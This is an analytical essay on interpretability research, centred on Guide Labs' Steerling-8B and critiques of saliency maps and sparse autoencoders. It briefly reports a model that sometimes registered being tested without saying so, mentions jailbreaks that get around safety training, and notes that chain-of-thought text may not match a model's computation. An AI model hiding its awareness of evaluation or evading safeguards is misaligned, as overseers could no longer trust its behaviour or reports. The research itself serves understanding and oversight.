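# Guide Labs' case for language models that are interpretable by design

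## Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument and what Guide Labs takes from it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a model produces its outputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are hard to explain. A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training texts well, but nobody chooses what the individual numbers stand for.

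Most researchers take the finished model as given and look for explanations afterwards. Julius Adebayo, in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), likened this to "reading tea leaves". Adebayo, who earned a doctorate from MIT in 2022 according to MIT News, is co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs. The San Francisco company trains language models that are interpretable by design, which means it constrains the training so that certain explanations of the outputs will be valid.

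Adebayo reasons that ordinary training rewards only prediction. A model may hold the same idea in several internal forms, and an outside tool cannot identify which of them matters. A post-hoc explanation, meaning one worked out after training for a model that was not trained to support it, therefore rests on a guess about how the model organises what it has learned. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* states that interpretability "has to be designed in".

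The tools he has in mind include probes, feature attributions and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) to see whether they contain certain information, such as the grammatical role of a word. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it matters to the output. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that single features will match ideas a person recognises. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the internal computations of trained networks.

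*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's main technical report, is milder than the tea-leaves comparison. It grants that each of these methods can in principle succeed, but objects that ordinary training does not guarantee that an explanation will be faithful, meaning true of what the model computes and not merely plausible.

In their place, the report sets out three questions that a user should be able to ask about any output:

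- **Which input tokens mattered?** The answer is the change in the output's logit when a placeholder meaning "nothing here" replaces a token. For token *i* the score is the logit with the token present minus the logit with the token absent.
- **Which concepts drove it?** A concept, in the company's usage, pairs a variable that the model computes with and a description that a person can recognise, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or "sarcasm". The logit then splits into a sum: one contribution from each concept, plus a residual that no concept accounts for.
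- **Which training texts does it resemble?** The answer is a ranked list of the texts that the model represents most similarly. Guide Labs does not claim that those texts caused the output.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Adebayo calls the company's approach "a new paradigm", but in the technical report Madsen and colleagues write that the recipe itself is not new. They trace its elements to earlier work, including a paper by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018) urged people who make consequential decisions with a model to use one they can read. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or secret because somebody owns it. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler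 model that imitates most of what the black box does.

Rudin first argues that if an explanation, as a readable imitation of a black box, matched it perfectly, users could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. If they still need both, the explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person facing a particular decision cannot tell whether the explanation is right about it.

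Taken alone, the 90% figure is weaker than it looks, because anyone able to run both models on a case can see whether their outputs agree. Rudin considers it a more important problem that the two models may reach the same output in different ways. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Since both factors correlate with race in the data, an imitation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. The explanation it produced for a defendant would then be "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", which would be a false account of the original model even if every prediction matched.

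Rudin suspects that something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the dependence on race may come from ProPublica's approximation and not from COMPAS itself. She does not claim to know, and outsiders cannot settle the question while the formula is secret. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations".

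### The three-rule list

COMPAS also serves Rudin as evidence that a readable model need not be a worse one. By her count the score draws on more than 130 factors. She sets it against a list that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

1. is male and aged 18 to 20, or
2. is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
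3. has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

The list may look like a rule of thumb, but CORELS arrives at it by searching for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ sets how much a rule must reduce the error for the algorithm to add it. At λ = 0.01, the reduction must be at least one percentage point. Searches of this kind are hard in general, but CORELS found the provably best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

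A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make typing errors. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent mistakes, the share is about 73%. Such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

The comparison supports some of Rudin's conclusions better than others. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if its owner published it. It is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complex. The rule list shows that using more than 130 factors did not visibly improve accuracy on this task, but it does not show that a short model could replace a deep neural network.

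Her more general claim about accuracy is also usually summarized too broadly. She calls it a myth that accuracy *must* be traded off against interpretability. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns such as age or number of prior offences. On such data, simple and complex methods often perform about equally once someone has prepared it well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But being able to read the models let the team find mistakes in the data, and this improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

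She concedes that, for images, deep learning has major advantages and interpretability is harder to define. Her example is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it derives from. She limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models, and allows that some applications may need a black box, though she had not encountered one. Her cases do not include text generation, so whether her optimism applies to it is a separate empirical question. Guide Labs has tried to answer it by building a model, Steerling-8B.

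### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, to explain why an accurate model that people can read might exist. For a given dataset, the "Rashomon set" contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Because the data are finite, this set may include many models that work quite differently. If it is large and varied enough, some of its members are probably close to simple functions, and then the set contains simple models too. Rudin offers this as a hypothesis and warns that the simple models may be hard to find. She considers it an advantage to have many models, since experts can pick the one they find easiest to understand without giving up accuracy.

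Guide Labs draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same effect. Madsen and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. They cite work by Brunet and others in which the same feature had opposite signs in models of nearly identical accuracy. They propose setting the list of concepts, the placeholder for missing input and the formula for adding up contributions before training starts, so that every run shares them.

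This second inference is a weak objection to explaining deployed models. When it launched in 2024, Guide Labs gave the example of a loan officer who wants to verify whether a model relies unfairly on gender or race. The officer needs the truth about the model that is turning applicants down. If that model relies on gender, the finding is still true even if another training run might have produced an equally accurate model that ignored gender. If anything, the finding is more damaging, since the lender could have had the other model. The same objection would also apply to Rudin's rule list, because many other models perform about as well, yet its three rules correctly describe how it works. Discrediting a post-hoc explanation requires evidence that it is false of the model in question, which the Rashomon effect does not provide.

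The worry has more force when people want an explanation to hold beyond the model it came from. A biologist may read a model's important features as facts about a disease. A rejected borrower may pay down debt as advised, then reapply and be scored by a retrained model. A shared set of concepts would help, at least in comparing one version with the next. It would not remove the problem, because different runs still yield different parameters, as Guide Labs acknowledges. Two runs could use the same list of concepts and attribute the same output to different ones.

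### How much of the model is open to view

Rudin's rule list is transparent throughout, and a defendant could work out his own prediction with a pencil. Guide Labs promises something more limited. Madsen and colleagues call it a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and disclaim any understanding of every neuron. Their definition of inherent interpretability, the company's term for interpretability by design, has five conditions:

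- The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes an input or a concept.
- Training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind.
- The human description of each concept must be accurate.
- The concepts must account for at least a set share of the prediction, with the residual reported openly.

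A model could meet all five even if nobody understood how it computes its concepts. Users might see exactly how much "financial distress" added to a logit, but not how the model derived that concept from the words of a loan application. Rudin does allow for a spectrum between full transparency and light constraint. Her bird classifier also adds a readable layer to the end of an ordinary deep network, and Guide Labs' design is much closer to that classifier than to the rule list.

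One of the company's own researchers had already made this criticism of such designs. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) divided the field into an "intrinsic" camp, which holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and a "post-hoc" camp, which holds that they can also explain black boxes, though with difficulty. They criticised both. Post-hoc researchers kept proposing methods and then debunking them, with no guaranteed way to recognise a good one. In intrinsic models, often only one part was constrained to be interpretable. Older translation networks, for instance, used attention, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can inspect. But the items being summed came from a black-box network that had already mixed the words together, so a large weight at one position did not show that the word there was important.

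The 2024 paper proposed changes to training as a possible solution. One was to hide parts of the input during training, so that hiding a word later would be a fair test of its importance. Andreas Madsen, the paper's first author, has since joined Guide Labs, which extended the idea from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to the main training run. Guide Labs lists the paper as a statement of its own perspective. According to the paper, people who choose a model for its built-in explanations should also measure whether those explanations are faithful, and this now applies to the company's work.

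### Does the argument reach mechanistic interpretability?

Rudin was writing about explanations that imitate a model's outputs. Her opening dilemma applies much less to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the steps by which a network reaches those outputs. A complete description of the steps would amount to the network itself, but a partial description can still be true, just as a wiring diagram of a radio's tuner can be correct while leaving out the rest of the radio. Her point that two models can agree on outputs for different reasons is, if anything, a reason to study a network's internal computation.

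The same dilemma applies when the description of a model's internals is itself a trained imitation. An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites, and the part it misses may matter. The problem is clearer in a more recent method from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a passage of text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. That reward does not directly require the text to be faithful. The researchers still found that the descriptions grew more informative during training, and used them in auditing Claude Opus 4.6, where they helped to reveal that the model had sometimes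 registered that it was being tested without saying so.

A close reconstruction does not establish that every sentence of the text is true of the activation. Someone with a single description is therefore in much the same position as Rudin's reader with an explanation that is right nine times in ten. The means of checking have changed, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with independent methods, and researchers with access to a network's internals can also alter an activation and see whether the output changes as the description implies. Only experiments can settle how often explanations pass these checks.

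## Tests of explanations made after training

In 2018, people often used saliency maps to explain image classifiers. A saliency map is a feature attribution in the form of a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered. People judged these maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter check, breaking the network to see whether the map changes. Adebayo still puts this check first in his case against post-hoc explanation.

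### Saliency maps of broken networks

In the first test, the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its map matches that of a properly trained network, the map cannot explain what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to their labels.

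Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel, but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs neither a model nor training data. The plain gradient and GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer, both passed the test because they changed when the network changed.

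Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the randomisation scrambled the signs, which separate pixels that count for the prediction from pixels that count against it. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

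A check of this kind can rule out a map but can't confirm one, because a map can depend on the model and still describe it falsely. The check also rejected only certain formulas. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it compared that leaves gradients unmodified responds to random weights. Adebayo distinguishes less between methods in his essay for Guide Labs. He shows fifteen attribution methods applied to a network with a random last layer and objects that the results look plausible, although his 2018 paper had warned against judging maps by how they look.

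Adebayo later studied whether explanations help people find faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), he and his colleagues planted bugs in image classifiers. The attributions revealed when a classifier relied on the background of a picture, but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. In a user study, participants recognised defective models mainly from their predictions, not from the attributions. In 2022 his group trained models to rely on spurious signals, which are cues that go with the right label only by accident. The explanations did little to help people who did not know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. This finding is more damaging than the randomisation results, because an auditor usually does not know in advance what is wrong.

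### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For SAEs, Guide Labs relies mainly on Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active for a given activation. The decoder stores one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

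- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers then ran standard tests. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe a feature from texts that activate it, and another use the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. To test causal editing, they replaced the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its people speak. The score averages success at changing the intended fact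 and success at preserving the others.

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The other results below are averages over three runs of one SAE design on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
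| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each version was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

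The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can turn that component any way within those right angles. The encoder is trained without restriction, and the interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. However, when the researchers raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, the scores fell only modestly, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing.

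Part of the explanation is that the tests don't separate good results from bad ones well. An edit that does nothing earns about half the maximum score for causal editing, because it leaves every other fact unchanged. One collapsed baseline on Meta's Llama-3-8B reconstructed none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) re-ran the usual benchmarks on an unchanged SAE with new random seeds. He calculates that two single-run scores for one-feature probing must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.721 and 0.692. On artificial data he built with known features, one benchmark in the standard suite ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, although sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well.

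Korznikov and colleagues accordingly call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Adebayo goes further and writes that SAE explanations are often not grounded in what the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), would be a better citation for that claim. They reused the idea of the 2018 weight test, training SAEs on language models with random parameters, and got features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A high interpretability score can therefore reflect patterns in the text, which reach the activations even when the model has learned nothing. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the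 automated scoring.

### Different runs, different features

If SAE features were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed and matching their features as well as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the matched encoder vectors and the matched decoder vectors. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

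Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. SAEs were more stable with older designs and less stable with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

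Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Individually they rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the labels on individual features may be arbitrary even though the underlying structure is stable. GPT-2 is a small model and the dictionaries had only 16,384 features, so the results may be worse at larger scale.

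### Google DeepMind's practical test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, rather than whether they find true features. The task was to recognise prompts with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks (wordings that get around a model's safety training). The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

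An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector built on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector built on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

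SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could uncover such problems about as well. The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority but said that SAEs were not useless. Goodfire, an interpretability company that uses SAEs, replies that such evaluations may underrate them because most rely on clean labels and on test data that differs little from the training data. The second objection does not fit the DeepMind study well, since that study did test on data that differed from the training data.

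The result is awkward for Guide Labs too, because the linear probe that performed best is itself a tool applied after training, and it worked on a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

### Why each method falls short

Madsen and colleagues argue that each of these tools measures something other than what its users want to know. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. They cite experiments in which probes recovered linguistic information from randomised embeddings or found properties that the model ignored in its predictions. Knowing that information is present is enough to detect harmful prompts, but not to explain why a model refused a loan.

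Gradients are flawed in a different way, because they describe the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing. Suppose a word with strength *x* adds min(*x*, 1) to a logit, and *x* is 2. The slope there is zero, so the gradient makes the word look irrelevant, but deleting it would lower the logit by 1.

The right test of a word's importance is how much the prediction changes without it, but researchers who delete the word have to put something in its place. If they use zeros, a random word or a symbol absent from the training data, the change in the logit combines the loss of the word with the effect of unfamiliar input. A separate objection to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that a feature may help reconstruct an activation without affecting the prediction.

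Madsen and colleagues extend the criticism to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Ordinary training does not require this text to match the computation, so a model may write a plausible derivation for an answer it reached in another way. They overstate the point when they say the text is not coupled to the computation, because most language models take their own reasoning as input while producing the answer. The text can therefore influence the answer even if it is an incomplete account of the computation.

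They also cite Méloux and others (2025) to argue that post-hoc attributions are not identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the available evidence is compatible with more than one answer. SAE features are a good example, since many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well. But the claim is too broad if it covers all attributions. The change in a logit when a particular placeholder replaces a particular word is a definite number that anyone with the model can compute, although it is an open question whether the placeholder really represents the word's absence. A unique answer can also be wrong, since a company can fix a single list of concepts in advance and still describe some of them incorrectly.

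### From the tools to the model

Adebayo titles the next step of his argument "The Model is the Problem". He thinks the tools fail because ordinary training puts no constraints on how a model organises its knowledge, not because they are badly designed. This argument works only if ordinary training also leaves no legible structure for a better tool to find.

Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows why a tool's failure does not establish that premise. They generated artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a list of 3,200, so the data had exactly the structure that an SAE is designed to find. When every direction was equally common, one popular SAE design reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic,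 TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7 to 9%. The structure was present in every test, but whether it was found depended on the tool. The saliency tests support the same conclusion, since the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had opposite results on the same networks.

Adebayo offers one piece of evidence about a model instead of a tool. A network trained on Manhattan taxi rides gave nearly perfect directions, but the map researchers recovered from it was full of impossible streets. This shows that a model can predict accurately without a coherent internal map. However, this example covers only one kind of model on a narrow task, and researchers found the flaw by examining the network after training.

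Madsen and colleagues' milder claim, that ordinary training does not *guarantee* faithful explanations, is easier to defend, and these experiments don't contradict it. But training can produce structure that its objective doesn't specify if that structure helps with prediction, and finding out how often this happens requires studying the networks themselves. A lender who has to justify every refusal may not want to rely on it happening, and so has a reason to prefer a model trained to produce faithful explanations, provided that the training works.

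## The model Guide Labs built and what its measurements show

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to try to show that such training works. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. It is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in, beginning where it is most confident, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. It was trained to restore randomly masked tokens, so it learned to treat a mask as the absence of content.

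The concepts enter near the end of the network. For each position, the network computes a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes *h* to a linear output layer, which turns it into a logit for every possible token. Steerling-8B has a concept bottleneck in between, a layer that rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

*h* = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + residual

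Guide Labs fixed the names of the 33,732 labelled concepts before training, and the model found the 101,196 discovered concepts by itself. Each concept has its own vector. At each position, it also has an activation between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the vector goes into the sum. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

The labels also come from language models. One model tagged 44 million short passages, a clustering program grouped the tags, and the same model named the groups. A smaller model then labeled the whole training corpus with the resulting concepts. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token.

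Madsen and colleagues train the model to reduce four losses, or penalties:

- **Language-modelling loss** penalises wrong guesses at masked tokens.
- **Concept loss** penalises activations that disagree with a passage's labels.
- **Reconstruction loss** trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever part of *h* the labelled concepts leave over.
- **Independence loss** penalises linear overlap between the labelled and the discovered part.

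They also switch off some of the residual at random during training, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

### Why the sum is always exact

Because the output layer is linear, each part of the hidden state has its own share of the logit. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about a borrower, and the logit for "default" is 4.0. The split might be

4.0 = 1.2 (labelled) + 2.3 (discovered) + 0.5 (residual).

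The 1.2 divides further, perhaps into 0.9 from "financial distress" and 0.3 from other labelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that no approximation is involved. They are right, but the exactness comes from how they define the residual. If *k* is the labelled part and *u* the discovered part, the residual is *h* − *k* − *u*, and therefore

*k* + *u* + (*h* − *k* − *u*) = *h*.

The split is exact whatever *k* and *u* are. Replacing all the concept vectors with random ones might give 4.0 = −3.0 + 0.8 + 6.2, which is just as exact but explains nothing. An SAE fitted to the last hidden state of an ordinary model would also split every logit as exactly as Steerling-8B does, if its users kept the error term, the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

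Deleting the bottleneck from the finished model would therefore also leave its output unchanged, as long as nobody was steering it. This is hard to reconcile with the company's requirement that the variables in an explanation be part of the computation. Guide Labs had described an earlier design without a residual, in which predictions had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested that option on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, found that it predicted text much less well, and kept the residual. Without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with it.

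The explanation must also predict what happens when someone changes a concept. Setting "financial distress" to zero lowers the logit by exactly 0.9, provided the residual keeps its old value. (Recomputing the residual would cancel the edit.) But the prediction covers only one logit at one step, not the text the model then writes.

The masks are more distinctive. The company requires that training prepare a model for whatever change an explanation relies on, and Steerling-8B was trained on a vast number of texts with tokens masked. However, its reported scores for input tokens are less direct than the company's definition, because they come from integrated gradients, with the path starting from the mask instead of a blank image. Training covers only the two ends of that path, not the blends of mask and word in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made of states the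 model was trained on. Replacing the word with the mask and measuring the change would avoid those untrained blends.

So for concepts, the case depends on the two remaining requirements, that the concepts account for most of the prediction and that their names are accurate.

### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the first of these with a score called concept contribution. They add the absolute values of the two concept shares of the logit and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all three shares. In the invented example, this gives (1.2 + 2.3) / 4.0 = 0.875. The measured average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, and it rises to 0.893 after the company fine-tunes the model to follow instructions.

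Because the score uses absolute values, it can be high even when the labelled and discovered parts largely cancel. If the labelled part contributed +10, the discovered part −9 and the residual +3, the logit would again be 4.0 and the score would be 19/22, or 0.86, even though the residual contributed three-quarters of the net result.

A bigger limitation is that the score counts labelled and discovered concepts together, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figures. The score would stay the same if the labelled concepts supplied 0.1 of the logit and the discovered ones 3.4. Discovered concepts have no description until someone works one out after training. The reconstruction loss updates only the part of the network that computes these concepts, so it does not train the rest of the model to be easier to describe. This makes discovered concepts much like the features of an SAE that learns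 alongside the model. If they account for most of the prediction, users face much the same naming problem that Guide Labs criticises in SAEs.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the residual matters little, reporting that its removal from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the harm from training without a residual, since a model can need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. But this test, too, treats labelled and discovered concepts as one group.

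### Whether the names are accurate

For each labelled concept, Madsen and colleagues take the tokens that its vector promotes most strongly and have a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's name and description. The average rating is 3.77, where 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit with minor noise. The rating model, Mistral-Small, also tagged the passages and named the concepts, so its ratings may favour its own wording.

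The model also recognises labelled concepts in new text. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2%, which means the model scores a concept that is present above one that is absent roughly 96% of the time. The reference labels were generated automatically and are imperfect. A judge rated their relevance to passages the labelling model had not seen at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

The only study with human participants tested the concept library, not the model. The researchers sampled 100 concepts and, for each one, listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine participants saw only the words, wrote a name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They rated the list recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

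In a second round, eight participants rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the human-written names averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or lower, so the participants were not just approving any plausible name.

The study is good evidence that the language model can name a group of passages. It does not test whether the variable called "financial distress" inside Steerling-8B tracks financial distress, because the word lists came from labelled text. The researchers could have run the whole study before training Steerling-8B.

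### Concept leakage

A concept variable can also carry information that its description leaves out, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. In the loan example, the activation of "financial distress" might rise slightly when an applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic group. It would still be correct that the variable added 0.9 to the logit, but a loan officer who read the label "financial distress" would not learn that ethnicity was part of the reason.

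Leakage arises because the language-modelling loss rewards any information that improves prediction, and an activation can carry extra information because it can take any value between 0 and 1. The main safeguard is teacher forcing, which replaces the model's own activations with the passage's labels in some training steps. A label is either 0 or 1 and cannot also encode information about ethnicity, so the output layer learns to use the concept as labelled.

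In an experiment on a smaller model, the researchers let the share of replaced activations fall to zero early in training. The model predicted text as well as before, but the match between concept vectors and names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept the share at one half. Evidently the model could predict well without the concepts keeping their meanings. For Steerling-8B, the researchers held the share at one half during the main run and lowered it to zero over the last 150 billion tokens, because a model in use has no labels to rely on. The match did not deteriorate and was 3.77 afterwards.

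However, that score depends only on a concept's vector, and leakage like that in the loan example would affect the activation. The independence loss would not detect it either, because it compares the labelled part with the discovered part and does not measure what the labelled part contains. That loss also worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, the last stage of training. None of the company's four interpretability scores measures leakage directly. A lender could test for it by changing the name on an application and checking whether "financial distress" moves, and this test is easier to run because the variable is labelled.

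### Steering

If the concepts do what their names suggest, changing them should change the model's behaviour accordingly. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports Guide Labs' most striking result of this kind. The researchers gave Steerling-8B prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard dataset. The model gave harmful answers to 80% of them without intervention and to 29% with concept control. Guide Labs reports that this was better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

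Concept control combined two interventions. The first suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers. The second recorded the concept activations behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on the model when it received a harmful prompt. The second intervention shows that the activations control the output, but it is weak evidence that anyone understands the concepts, since one can copy a whole pattern without knowing what its parts mean. It also requires someone to decide beforehand which prompts are harmful. Guide Labs does not state how many prompts it used or how often the intervention would block harmless requests.

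The comparison with fine-tuning is also weak, because the fine-tuned model was built on Meta's LLaMA-8B, not Steerling-8B. The two models may have differed before either method was applied. A fair test would fine-tune Steerling-8B.

In a more informative comparison, Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, either by adding the concept's vector to the model's hidden states or by putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A judge model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

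| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the last 150 billion tokens | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but damaged the writing, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model's training had never included such steering, so the design did not meet one of its own requirements. They added short phases of training with steering, and the results improved, but steering still only roughly matched prompting on the earlier version.

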